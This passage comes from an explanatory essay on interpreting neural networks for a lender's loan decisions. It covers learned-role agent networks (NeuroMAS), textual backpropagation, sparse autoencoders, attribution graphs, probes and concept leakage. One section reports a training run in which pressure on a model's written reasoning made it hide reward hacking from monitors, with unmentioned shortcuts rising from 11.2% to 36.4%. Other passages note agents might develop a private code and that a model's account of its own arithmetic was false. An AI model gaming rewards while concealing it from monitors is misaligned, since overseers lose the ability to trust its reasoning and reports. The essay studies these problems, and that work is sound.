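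Agents with learned roles are attractive for explainability because their intermediate values would be sentences. If agents could learn their own features and still express them in English, designers wouldn't have to choose between good features and readable ones.

### How NeuroMAS works

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroMAS*, built the most literal version of this idea, a layered network in which every node is a language model and every connection carries text. The smallest version is a chain of three nodes, each of which reads the question. The first writes a message to the second, the second writes a message to the output node, and the output node gives the answer. A five-node version has two layers of two nodes plus the output node, and a seven-node version has three layers of two plus the output node. In both, each node writes a separate message to every node in the next layer.

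A node's prompt contains the question, the incoming messages, the node's position in the network and the format for its reply, but no job title such as "planner" or "critic". A fixed program splits the reply into messages and delivers them. If the reply is malformed, the program sends all of it to the first recipient and nothing to the others.

All the nodes run on one shared language model whose weights never change. In most of the experiments this was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. The nodes differ in their adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that each belong to one node. In place of a weight matrix W in the shared model, a node uses W + BA, where A and B are thin matrices with far fewer numbers than W. Each adapter has about 2.3 million trainable weights, against roughly 600 million in the shared model. A new node starts with B set to zero, so at first it behaves exactly like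 the shared model.

Ordinary training works backwards through a network, calculating how a small change in each hidden value would change the error. That isn't possible here, because the hidden values are words, and a word can't change by a small amount. Lu and colleagues use REINFORCE, an older method that needs only a score at the end. The system answers a question, and the answer earns a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then adjusts each node's adapter to reduce

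−(r − b) × (average log-probability of the words that node wrote)

where b is a running average of recent rewards. Suppose b is 0.4. After a right answer, r − b is 0.6, and every node becomes more likely to write what it just wrote. After a wrong answer, r − b is −0.4, and every node becomes less likely to. The average also moves, to 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 after the right answer, so further successes count for slightly less.

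NeuroMAS gives no node its own reward, and nobody labels the messages. In concept bottleneck terms, the λ that ties the middle of the system to human labels is zero. NeuroMAS also isn't a bottleneck, because every node can see the original question. A bottleneck model decides from the features alone, y = f(g(x)), while the output node in NeuroMAS computes something closer to f(g(x), x) and can ignore its messages and answer the question directly.

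### What the learned roles add

Lu and colleagues compared NeuroMAS with a single model trained using the same method and reward. They gave the single model a larger adapter so that it had as many trainable weights (6.9 million) as the three-node network. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | Science (ARC) | Navigation | Algebra | Physics | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
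| Single model, prompted only | 24.5 | 40.5 | 22.0 | 17.6 | 24.0 | 11.0 |
| Single model, trained | 46.0 | 42.0 | 29.0 | 24.5 | 43.0 | 17.7 |
| MALT: three trained agents with assigned roles | 53.5 | 43.0 | 35.0 | 31.4 | 38.0 | 29.3 |
| NeuroMAS, three nodes | 56.5 | 45.5 | 39.0 | 44.1 | 48.0 | 30.5 |
| NeuroMAS, seven nodes | 53.5 | 51.0 | 42.0 | 39.2 | 43.5 | 31.7 |

On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the three-node network scored 56.5% and the single model 46.0%. Both had the same number of trainable weights, but the network took three runs of the language model per question and the single model took one. Lu and colleagues checked whether the extra runs explained the gain, though only on algebra. When the single model answered three times and took a majority vote, it scored 37%, compared with 39% for the three-node network. With seven runs each, the single model scored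 32% and the network 42%.

The comparison with MALT matters more for the choice between named and learned roles. MALT trains three agents that its designers assigned to generate, verify and refine an answer. NeuroMAS beat it by 3 points on ARC, about 1 on coding and nearly 13 on physics. Some of this gap may come from training, because MALT uses a different method. Lu and colleagues didn't run a cleaner experiment, which would give NeuroMAS's own nodes written roles and train them in the same way.

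#### Larger networks

Larger networks of agents should do better if the analogy with deep learning holds, and on the navigation task they did when Lu and colleagues grew them in stages. They trained three nodes, copied those adapters into a five-node network, trained again, and repeated the process for seven. Accuracy rose from 45.5% with three nodes to 48.0% with five and 51.0% with seven. When they trained the larger networks from scratch, accuracy fell to 41.0% with five nodes and 40.5% with seven.

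The navigation questions have yes/no answers, so random guessing would get about half of them right. Growing the network raised its accuracy from below that level to just above it. On ARC, the grown networks did slightly worse as they got larger, and with a different shared model, Gemma-3-1B, accuracy dropped from 44.5% with three nodes to 41.0% with seven.

The scores also depend partly on the random seed. In a set of shorter training runs, tested on 120 ARC questions, the same three-node design scored 48.3% with one seed and 43.3% with another. The 10.5-point gap over the single model is about twice that difference, so it is probably real, but many of the smaller gaps in the table might disappear in a rerun.

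Lu and colleagues also tried a larger shared model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on a mathematics competition from February 2026. The three-node network solved five of the 33 problems (15.2%), and no other method solved more than three (9.1%). They chose a hard test because the larger model already scored 82.5% on ARC and 86% on navigation from a single prompt with no extra training. On those two tasks, replacing the small model with a larger one trained to reason helped far more than organising small ones into a network.

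### The efficiency theorem

Lu and colleagues also prove that a network of agents can need fewer trainable weights than a single model. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The ideal solution breaks down into a fixed number of simpler parts, and the network can be arranged to match them.
- Each part gets more accurate at a certain rate as its agent gains trainable weights.
- Mistakes don't snowball, so the error in the final answer is at most a constant times the sum of the errors in the parts.
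- A single model, which has to learn the whole task at once, improves at a slower rate.

With enough weights, the best possible network therefore has a lower error than the best possible single model. With K parts and q trainable weights, the network's error is at most proportional to K^(1+1/a) × q^(−1/a), and the single model's is at least proportional to q^(−1/b), where b is larger than a. For example, if a is 2, b is 4 and every constant is 1, the theorem guarantees a network with three parts an advantage once q passes 729. With ten parts, the threshold rises to a million, because each agent gets a smaller share of the weights and there are more places where errors can occur.

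The theorem depends mostly on the last assumption, that a single model is worse at tasks that can be broken down, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage may vanish if a single model learns the same breakdown internally, which is what people generally suppose hidden layers do. They also exclude tasks that need "one indivisible global judgment", and they say the theorem describes what the best network could achieve, without guaranteeing that training will find that network.

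The proof does not require the roles to be learned. A lender's system with one named evaluator for each part of the task would satisfy the same assumptions if the designers had divided the task correctly. The theorem therefore supports dividing the work, but it gives no reason to prefer a learned division to one the designers choose.

### Learning the instructions instead of the weights

The Agentic Neural Network also arranges agents in layers and improves them by training, but the training changes their written instructions. *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Systems via Textual Backpropagation* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system divides a task into subtasks and gives one to each layer. A selector agent picks each layer's team from a pool of candidates, and the team's output becomes the next layer's input.

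When the system does badly on a training task, a language model reads the full record of inputs and outputs and writes two kinds of criticism. Global criticism covers how the task is divided and how information flows between layers. Local criticism covers one team's prompts, members and connections. In a lending system, for example, local criticism might be that an agent counted a one-off bonus as salary, and the revised prompt would tell the agent to exclude one-off payments. The system keeps earlier criticism so that new revisions don't undo old ones. It also checks that each revised team has the right format and isn't nearly identical to an existing one. After training, the pool of teams and prompts stays fixed.

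Ma and colleagues write these steps as equations resembling those used to train a neural network. One equation multiplies the global criticism by β and the local criticism by 1 − β, then adds the two. Both criticisms are text, so the equation only loosely describes asking a model to consider them together. Ma and colleagues explain that their "textual gradients" are suggestions rather than mathematical derivatives.

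The approach improves results. With GPT-4, the system solved 87.8% of a standard set of coding problems, compared with 71.7% for GPT-4 alone and 85.8% for the best competing method. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it scored 80.0%, compared with 77.6% for the best competing method. Teams that had learned from those problems also did better on two years of problems from a harder competition, without further training. The quality of the criticism seems to matter, at least for code. GPT-4o-mini solved 90.9% of the coding problems with teams it trained, but only 72.7% with teams trained by the weaker GPT-3.5.

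This design has a clear advantage over NeuroMAS for explanation, because an auditor can read the prompts, compare them with last month's and see that the definition of salary has changed. NeuroMAS stores what a node has learned in an adapter of 2.3 million numbers. But the Agentic Neural Network's roles are only partly learned. People still have to supply the first teams and prompts, and training then edits the roles, so the design is halfway between named evaluators and NeuroMAS. A prompt also shows only what an agent was asked to do, and the agent may do something else.

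### Whether readable messages explain the answer

Anyone can read the messages in NeuroMAS, unlike the value of h₂ in the two-unit loan network. Lu and colleagues print three examples. In one, the nodes must find the mass of the mixture when a student adds 25 grams of salt to 1,000 grams of water. The options are 975, 1,000, 1,025 and 2,500 grams. Both first-layer nodes list the four options and answer 975. One second-layer node then adds 25 to 1,000 and answers 1,025. The other second-layer node and the output node also answer 1,025.

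Lu and colleagues describe this as the second layer correcting the first. That may be right, but the second-layer nodes also had access to the question, and neither of their messages mentions 975 or any error. They may have done the sum without using the first layer's output. The printed messages fit both accounts, so they don't show whether the first layer's mistake played any part in how the system reached its answer.

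Editing the messages could distinguish between these accounts. One test would be to delete the first layer's messages, or change "975" to "2,500", and see whether the second layer still answered 1,025. Another would be to change both second-layer messages to "B, 1,000 grams" and see whether the output node followed them or calculated the answer itself. Koh and colleagues ran tests of this sort on their named features and found a model whose units no longer represented what they were labeled as representing. Lu and colleagues report no test that edited a message, so nobody knows whether changing one changes the answer in the way its meaning implies.

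The other two examples raise similar doubts. One is a question about how many arms a young sea animal has if both parents have eight. One first-layer node adds the parents' arms together and gets 16, the other answers 8, and the second layer selects 8. In the other example, both first-layer nodes mostly copy out the answer options, and the output node has to choose between conflicting answers from the second layer. Lu and colleagues treat all three examples as illustrations rather than as their main evidence. They picked them from questions that the system got right, but a person contesting a decision would care more about the wrong answers.

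Their main evidence that the nodes have distinct roles comes from a trained five-node network. For each of the three kinds of prompt that nodes receive, they compared each adapter's predictions for the next word with those of the shared model without the adapter. They measured the difference using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical and can't exceed 1.

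| Adapter | First-layer prompts | Second-layer prompts | Output-node prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first layer | 0.0374 | 0.0009 | 0.0002 |
| From the second layer | 0.0003 | 0.0045 | 0.0007 |

Each adapter changes the model's behaviour mainly on the kind of prompt it was trained on. This is specialisation in a weak sense, because it shows where an adapter is active but not what it does there. An adapter that had learned only the layout of its training prompts might produce the same pattern.

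Two of the other experiments also suggest that the roles are loose. In one, Lu and colleagues grew a three-node network into a five-node one and trained it further. It reached 46% on navigation when they swapped the layers of the two trained hidden nodes and 48% when they left the nodes in place, while a network trained from scratch reached 41%. In the other, a set of shorter runs on ARC, removing the prompt line that gives a node's position raised average accuracy from about 45% to 50%. If each node had a well-defined job that depended on its place, both changes should have done more harm.

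Training also rewards messages that tend to come before right answers, whether or not the messages are true. If the salt-water question had come up in training, the right final answer would have earned a reward of 1, and the update would have made both first-layer nodes more likely to write "975" again. Such accidents may average out over many questions. But because the reward doesn't depend on what messages mean in English, nodes could in principle come to use ordinary words as a private code, a problem related to the leakage that affects named evaluators. The small divergences are mildly reassuring, since the adapters barely change the shared model's choice of words and the messages are probably still close to normal English. A longer training run might change that.

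The messages have one advantage over hidden units, which is that a person can show that a claim such as "The answer is 975 grams" is false. Lipton thought a contestable explanation needed this, but he also wanted the decision to change when someone refutes the claim. In the salt-water example, the claim was false and the decision was still right.

### Penalising what the messages contain

A developer worried about misleading messages could score the text as well as the answer, for instance by penalising undesirable content. But evidence from Google suggests that scoring what a model writes during training can backfire. The evidence concerns reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

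Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an analysis from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). To estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small run that did not contribute to any production model. During training, the use of words associated with hacking fell by 61% in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that the model was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

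In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that the direct pressure led the model to mention hacking less.

The run involved one model's reasoning, not messages between agents, and NeuroMAS avoids this pressure because its reward depends only on the final answer. But a lender could easily introduce it by penalising any message that mentioned an applicant's postcode. The nodes could then keep using the postcode without mentioning it, because every node can see the whole application. To find out whether they were, a loan officer would have to change the postcode and see whether the decision changed, and that test works just as well on a black box.

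## The case for interpreting the hidden layers directly

Changing an applicant's postcode and rerunning the network shows whether the postcode matters, but not how the network uses it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the inside of trained networks to learn how they compute their outputs. They think advocates of replacing hidden layers overstate the problem. If a network stores its features in superposition, a person who finds the right directions can name those features after training. A lender could then keep its end-to-end model without losing accuracy or having to decide in advance which questions to ask.

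### How a sparse autoencoder works

The best-known tool for finding these directions is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns from the first one's hidden values. It turns a list of hidden values h into a much longer list of feature activations a, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds h from that list:

a = ReLU(W₁h + b)

h′ = W₂a

Each column of W₂ is the direction that belongs to one feature. In the simplest version, these columns all have length one, and training minimises

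‖h − h′‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is zero when the rebuilt values match the originals. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows as more features become active, and λ sets its weight. Training uses no labels and doesn't change the original network.

The pentagon from the toy models of superposition, with five features in two dimensions, shows what the penalty does. Suppose only the first feature is present, at full strength. An autoencoder that has learned the five directions can rebuild the hidden values exactly by setting that feature to 1. It can also do so by setting the feature's two neighbours to 1.62 each, because their directions, scaled by that amount, add up to the first feature's direction. Both solutions have zero reconstruction error, but the penalty is λ for the first and 3.24λ for the second, so training favours the first, which is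 correct.

However, when two features that are not neighbours are active together, the penalty is lower for the wrong answer. It is 2λ for the two active features but only 0.62λ for representing the same input as 0.62 of the absent feature between them, so the autoencoder activates the absent one. The method works only to the extent that such combinations are rare.

A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer contains but not how the layer computed it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore used a relative called a cross-layer transcoder. It reads the values going into a layer and predicts what the layer's neurons will add to them, so its features can stand in for the calculation. A feature can also contribute to every later layer. The reconstruction error is summed over all the layers, and the penalty is

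λ Σ tanh(c × ‖Wᵢ‖ × aᵢ)

where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the size of the feature's outgoing weights and c is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty comes close to counting the active features. The largest transcoder had 30 million features and imitated Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024.

### How a feature gets its name

The autoencoder or transcoder produces numbered features, and a researcher has to work out what each one represents. They read the passages where the feature is most active, check which words it makes the model more likely to produce, and look at the features it connects to. Features that respond to one word or promote one word are the easiest to label. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to label.

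Nobody can label 30 million features by hand, so researchers also show a language model the passages that activate a feature most strongly and ask it to describe the feature. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from such descriptions but generally found human labels more reliable.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built an agent that tests its own labels for a model's features. For each label, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, runs them through the model, and revises the label where it fails. One feature in Google's Gemma 2 was first labeled as expressing knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but the tests showed that the feature responded mainly to informal French. For another feature, no single label was clearly best, because "coding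 snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" fit about equally well.

A revised label beat the original for 64% to 83% of features, depending on which language model wrote the labels. But each original was up against as many as four revisions. If all five labels were equally good, a revision would win 80% of the time by chance, so these percentages are weak evidence about whether revising helps. The French example is better evidence because it shows a plausible label that was wrong.

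### Testing a feature by changing it

A good label describes when a feature is active, but the model may not use that feature in its answer. To test whether it does, researchers change the feature's activation inside the original model and see whether the output changes. Koh and colleagues performed the same kind of intervention on their named features.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Texas are active as the model produces this answer. When the researchers suppressed them and activated California features found with a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This wouldn't have happened if the model had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, although the researchers found that such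 a link exists alongside the two-step route through Texas.

Interventions don't always give such tidy results. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model 36 + 59 and suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, it output 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model output 91.

### One medical answer from start to finish

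Lindsey and colleagues traced a simple medical decision in the same model. They described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about if the doctor could choose only one. The model answered "visual disturbances".

To see where this came from, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features affected one another and the answer. Each arrow's value is the first feature's activation times the weight connecting it to the second. For example, an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4 give a value of 0.8. A feature's total input is the sum of the values of the arrows leading into it. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential ones, and a researcher groups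 features with similar meanings.

The main path through the graph had three steps:

1. The prompt activated features for pregnancy, abdominal pain, headache, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests.
2. These activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, the main alternative, were also active.
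3. The pre-eclampsia features activated features for its other signs, including visual problems and protein in the urine, which were the model's two likeliest answers.

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the pre-eclampsia features in the original model. The features for other signs of pre-eclampsia became less active, and the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder disorders.

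This is close to what a system of named evaluators would provide, even though nobody had built an evaluator for pre-eclampsia. A doctor can follow the reasoning and dispute the diagnosis it rests on. But this was a textbook case, and the graph for a less obvious one was less clear. For a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model gave chest pain as the symptom to ask about. Features for acute coronary syndrome contributed to that answer, but the listed symptoms had only a weak effect on those features. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was comparing two diagnoses.

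Asking the model to explain itself is easier, but its explanation can be wrong. After adding 36 and 59, Claude said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but the graph showed one path estimating the sum while another worked out its last digit. This is a reason to prefer internal features to agents' written messages, at least when the two disagree.

### How much the method misses

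Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even when the method works, a researcher usually needs an hour or two to work out the overall picture. A lender could do this for a few disputed refusals but not for every applicant.

Reconstruction error is part of the trouble. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced a smaller model's neurons with transcoder features, the resulting model's most likely next word matched the original's only half the time, on passages that excluded the easiest predictions. Attribution graphs make up the difference with "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. When the researchers scrambled the spelling and capital letters of a request for password-stealing software, the model still refused, but nearly everything in the graph for the scrambled words was error.

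The graphs also do not explain how attention, the mechanism that moves information between words in a language model, selects which words to draw on. The method takes that selection as given. In one example, Claude correctly picked B when given three options for the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced this answer to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. The same gap could arise if a lender used a language model to choose between "approve" and "refuse" for a loan.

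Another problem is that features can split into narrower ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" but found no feature that was active in all of them. Larger transcoders made this worse, because their features were more specific. An auditor looking for "income stability" might find a dozen features that each cover some applicants, and would have to decide which ones belong together. A general feature can also leave out cases that narrower features cover, such as a feature for American cities that is not active for New York or Los Angeles.

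Rudin's objection to explaining a black box with an imitation also applies to a transcoder, which is an imitation. It has to match the values at every layer, a stricter test than matching the final answers, but it could still compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original network and in a version of the imitation adjusted to match the original exactly on a given prompt. One layer later, the effects were similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew over further layers. Researchers therefore need to test each important step in the original, as in the pre-eclampsia case.

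#### Simple probes

When people already know what they want to ask, a linear probe may work better. A probe is a weighted sum of hidden values, with weights fitted to labelled examples. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, used one to study a web-browsing agent that, in 32.6% of its 2,071 actions, tried to use buttons or search boxes that didn't exist.

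The probe predicted these mistakes before the agent had written anything, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.80. Shifting the hidden values along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the mistakes and spoiled 7% of the valid actions. Existing sparse autoencoders produced no interpretable features that accounted for the mistakes, perhaps partly because they had learned from ordinary text rather than from agents at work. Adjusting selected parts of the network fixed at most 8.9% of the mistakes.

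The probe also had weaknesses. It didn't explain why the agent invented buttons, and a small change in how the prompt listed the available actions removed much of the probe's steering effect. A probe is closer to a named evaluator than to a recovered feature, because a person chooses what it detects and supplies the labels. Unlike a named evaluator, it reads the hidden layer instead of the original input.

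### What the research teams do now

The two best-known teams in this field have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving specific safety problems and measuring whether its methods help.

Anthropic's interpretability team also changed its priorities a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, it had shifted towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of detail. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading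 that reasoning may catch fewer faults. Another is that the team increasingly has to investigate why models misbehaved. Lindsey sees a growing need to look inside models, but the new priorities make a full account of every decision less likely to arrive soon.

Some newer tools skip the numbered features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe hidden values in a few paragraphs and another to rebuild the values from that text. The rebuilt values captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. Training rewards only accurate rebuilding, without requiring the text to be true, and the descriptions sometimes include invented details. For instance, a description of a passage about a dynasty might name a king the passage never mentions.

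The descriptions have still helped people find real faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The team then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.

Other researchers have gone back to interpreting single neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed and rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. To detect harmful text, they chose neurons by what those neurons respond to. These generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If these findings hold up, people may need sparse autoencoders less than the theory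 of superposition suggested.

### Training a network to be easier to read

OpenAI has explored a middle course, the weight-sparse transformer. Transformers are the networks behind most language models. In a weight-sparse one, training forces most of the weights to zero, so each unit takes input from only a few others. The network still learns its own features but has far fewer connections to trace.

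In the two-unit loan network, for example, h₁ was hard to name because it mixed three inputs. If training allowed only two non-zero weights per unit and dropped years in the current job from h₁, the unit would depend only on income and debt, and "income left after debt" would be a reasonable name.

Someone would still have to propose that name and test it. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that their labelling agent also works on single neurons in weight-sparse transformers. The main drawback is that developers have to build the network with sparse weights, so a lender can't apply the method to its existing model without changing it. The limit on connections also restricts what a network of a given size can compute.

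### Uncertain names and uncertain evaluators

Suppose an auditor studies a lender's end-to-end network and finds a feature that is active for applicants with permanent contracts. Suppressing it turns several approvals into refusals, so the network uses it. The auditor calls it "income stability", but that name is a guess. The feature might instead respond to public-sector employers, who offer more permanent contracts, much as the "troubleshooting" feature turned out to respond to French.

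A developer wrote the named evaluator's question, "Is the applicant's income stable?", and anyone can see how the aggregator uses the answer. The uncertainty is instead about what the evaluator responds to in the bank statements. Evaluators do sometimes respond to something other than what they are named for, and this one, too, might be responding to the type of employer.

The auditor can test both the feature's label and the evaluator by comparing applicants who differ in income stability but not in employer, and the reverse. If the label is wrong, the auditor can correct it, but the network will go on making the same decisions. If the evaluator doesn't fit its question, the lender can reword the prompt or retrain the evaluator until it meets that stated standard.

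Named evaluators also make it easier to say what a decision did not depend on. If the aggregator uses only three answers, a loan officer can show that nothing else entered the final calculation, though the postcode could still have influenced one of the answers. With recovered features, the officer can show that income stability mattered, but finding no postcode feature wouldn't prove that the postcode had no effect, because its effect could have passed through the error nodes.

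## Whether evaluators measure what their names say

Named evaluators are usually deep networks, so a sceptic can object that the design only moves the opacity into the evaluators. Splitting an income-stability evaluator into smaller ones ("Is there a salary?", "Does it arrive every month?") repeats the problem, because each smaller evaluator is a network too. The splitting ends only at questions that ordinary code can answer, and a lender who had only such questions wouldn't need networks. The names may even make the problem worse, because most people will assume that a number labelled "income stability" measures income stability, while they wouldn't think they understood a hidden unit labelled h₂.

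The usual reply is that people don't need to see inside an evaluator if they can check its answers. Most people trust a thermometer on similar grounds, without knowing how it works. It is hard to check whether an applicant deserved a loan, because the lender has to wait years and never learns how the refused applicants would have done. But bank records show whether a payment went out on time, so clerks could mark the late payments in 400 statements and count how often the evaluator agrees. If it agrees on 95% of them, the margin of error is about two percentage points.

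### How far labels reach

This is a good reply for narrow questions of fact, but many evaluators answer subjective questions. *Measuring What Matters* lists the ten datasets used most often in 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and marks eight as having subjective features. These features include patterns in skin lesions and opinions of the food in restaurant reviews. If two dermatologists often disagree about a pattern, an evaluator's high agreement with one of them shows only that it imitates that dermatologist. The question "Is the applicant's income stable?" has the same problem when the applicant is a freelancer with regular clients.

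When a developer only writes a question for a language model, there may be no labels to check the answers against. The developer can pay for a few hundred labels, which is enough to estimate how often the model's answers match them overall, but not how often they match for freelancers if the sample includes only a dozen. A second language model could supply more labels cheaply, but it may make the same mistakes as the first.

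Even perfect agreement doesn't show what an evaluator responds to. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) credits two papers from 2021 with early evidence of this. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a network's output, and found that a network can predict a feature accurately while relying on parts of the image that don't show it. Mahinpei and colleagues found that when the features are probabilities rather than yes/no answers, the second stage can extract information from them about other features or the final answer, an effect researchers call leakage.

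### How a correct answer can leak

Suppose a system has to tell apart two equally common species of bird, A and B, and both always have striped wings. The true answer to "Is the wing striped?" is yes for every bird, so it gives no clue to the species. Now suppose the evaluator outputs 0.81 for every A and 0.79 for every B. Anyone checking these answers would count both as yes, and both are right. But the second stage can compute

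score = 100 × (answer − 0.80)

which is 1 for every A and −1 for every B, and so identify every bird. The stated explanation would be that this bird is an A because its wing is striped, which is equally true of every B.

Joint training encourages this. The usual penalty for a feature is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Splitting the outputs into 0.81 and 0.79, instead of using 0.80 for every bird, raises the average penalty by less than 0.0001 and reduces the share of misidentified birds from half to none. The weight λ on the feature errors would have to be in the thousands for the added penalty to outweigh that improvement.

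Because of the leak, corrections can also cause errors. If an expert confirms that a B has striped wings and replaces 0.79 with 1, the score becomes 20 and the system classifies the bird as an A.

There are two common ways to define leakage. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, compare accuracies:

Λ = max(model's accuracy − best accuracy possible from the true features, 0)

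In the bird example the best possible accuracy is 50% and the model's is 100%, so Λ is 50 points. The other definition uses mutual information, written I, which is the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An evaluator leaks information about the decision if

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where Ĉ is the evaluator's output, C is the true feature and Y is the correct final answer. For the two species, the left side is 1 bit and the right side is 0. Evaluators can also leak information about each other's features. The wing evaluator does this if its output reveals more about the beak than the stripes themselves do.

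Both definitions treat the human label as a complete description of the feature, which is questionable. If A has bolder stripes than B, the gap between 0.81 and 0.79 might reflect boldness, which a birdwatcher would still consider information about stripes. The definitions count this gap as leakage because the label records only yes or no. A yes/no label for stable income is the same for a civil servant and a contractor with two years of work lined up. A score that separates them leaks by definition, even if it measures stability better than the label does. The definitions also compare totals, so an evaluator that makes many mistakes can lose more information than it leaks and appear free of leakage.

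A leak as small as 0.02 does harm only if the aggregator amplifies it. In the lender's formula, stable income had a weight of 1.5, so a gap of 0.02 would move the score by 0.03. Setting the weights by hand, or limiting how large the learned ones can get, therefore gives some protection. This protection is weaker with dozens of evaluators, because many small leaks can add up.

### Leakage in trained models

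Leakage is easiest to see when the feature list is too short for the task. Kalampalikis and colleagues used pictures of clothing in ten classes, with eight features for broad categories such as tops. Someone who knows only that an item is a top has to guess between T-shirt, pullover and shirt, so even with all the true features, the best possible accuracy is 60.0%. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 91.2%, nearly as high as the black box (92.7%). Almost a third of its answers were right only because its features carried information they weren't supposed to.

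Checking the features against labels might not reveal leakage. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained models to recognise the shape of objects in the MPI3D image set from listed features such as colour and size. The models predicted every listed feature with 100% accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues then estimated leakage as the share of uncertainty about an unlisted property, the object's horizontal position, that the models' internal features removed beyond what the true features explained. They did the same on CIFAR-10, a set of everyday photographs, with 64 listed attributes and 79 unlisted ones.

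| Model | MPI3D: leaked | MPI3D: accuracy | CIFAR-10: leaked | CIFAR-10: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 19.8% | 72.1% |
| Concept bottleneck model | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.5% | 73.8% |
| Same, with the strongest penalty on leakage | 0.0% | 24.9% | 17.6% | 70.5% |

The bottleneck hardly changed how much unlisted information got through. On MPI3D, the drop to 24.9% once the leak was closed suggests that the original model had recognised shapes almost entirely through leakage, since colour and size carry little information about shape. The features even held some information about the object's vertical position, which was irrelevant to the task.

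#### Yes/no answers

The simplest remedy is to round each answer to yes or no before passing it on. Then 0.81 and 0.79 both become 1, and the difference between them can no longer reveal the species. A yes/no evaluator that always matches its label can't leak anything, so any leak must involve wrong answers, which people can find by checking the answers against the label. On the clothing pictures, two models with yes/no features scored 52.3% and 57.7%, both under the 60.0% ceiling.

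Rounding also discards uncertainty, because probabilities of 0.55 and 0.99 both become yes. CHiLL, the system that asked a language model about hospital records, did worse on all four of its tasks with yes/no answers than with probabilities. Some of that drop may have come from losing useful uncertainty about the features and some from removing leakage, but the scores don't show how much came from each.

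*Measuring What Matters* describes a way to test whether a model's probabilities express only uncertainty about which features are present or also carry other information. The researchers replaced the probabilities with the true answers in one run, and with the model's own answers rounded to yes or no in another. If the probabilities had expressed only uncertainty, the true answers should have improved the decisions. But in a model whose feature labels came from an automatic labeller, correcting all the uncertain features lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. On the automatically built feature lists in general, rounding did about as much damage as correcting, although it changed no feature from present to absent or the reverse, so the models had been relying on the exact probabilities.

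With lists based on the robots' actual parts and accurate labels, true answers helped more than rounded ones. According to the paper, a language model that answers fixed questions, with a rule that combines the answers, has the same design. Developers of such systems could run this test without retraining anything if they have true answers for a sample of cases.

#### Removing connections and adding penalties

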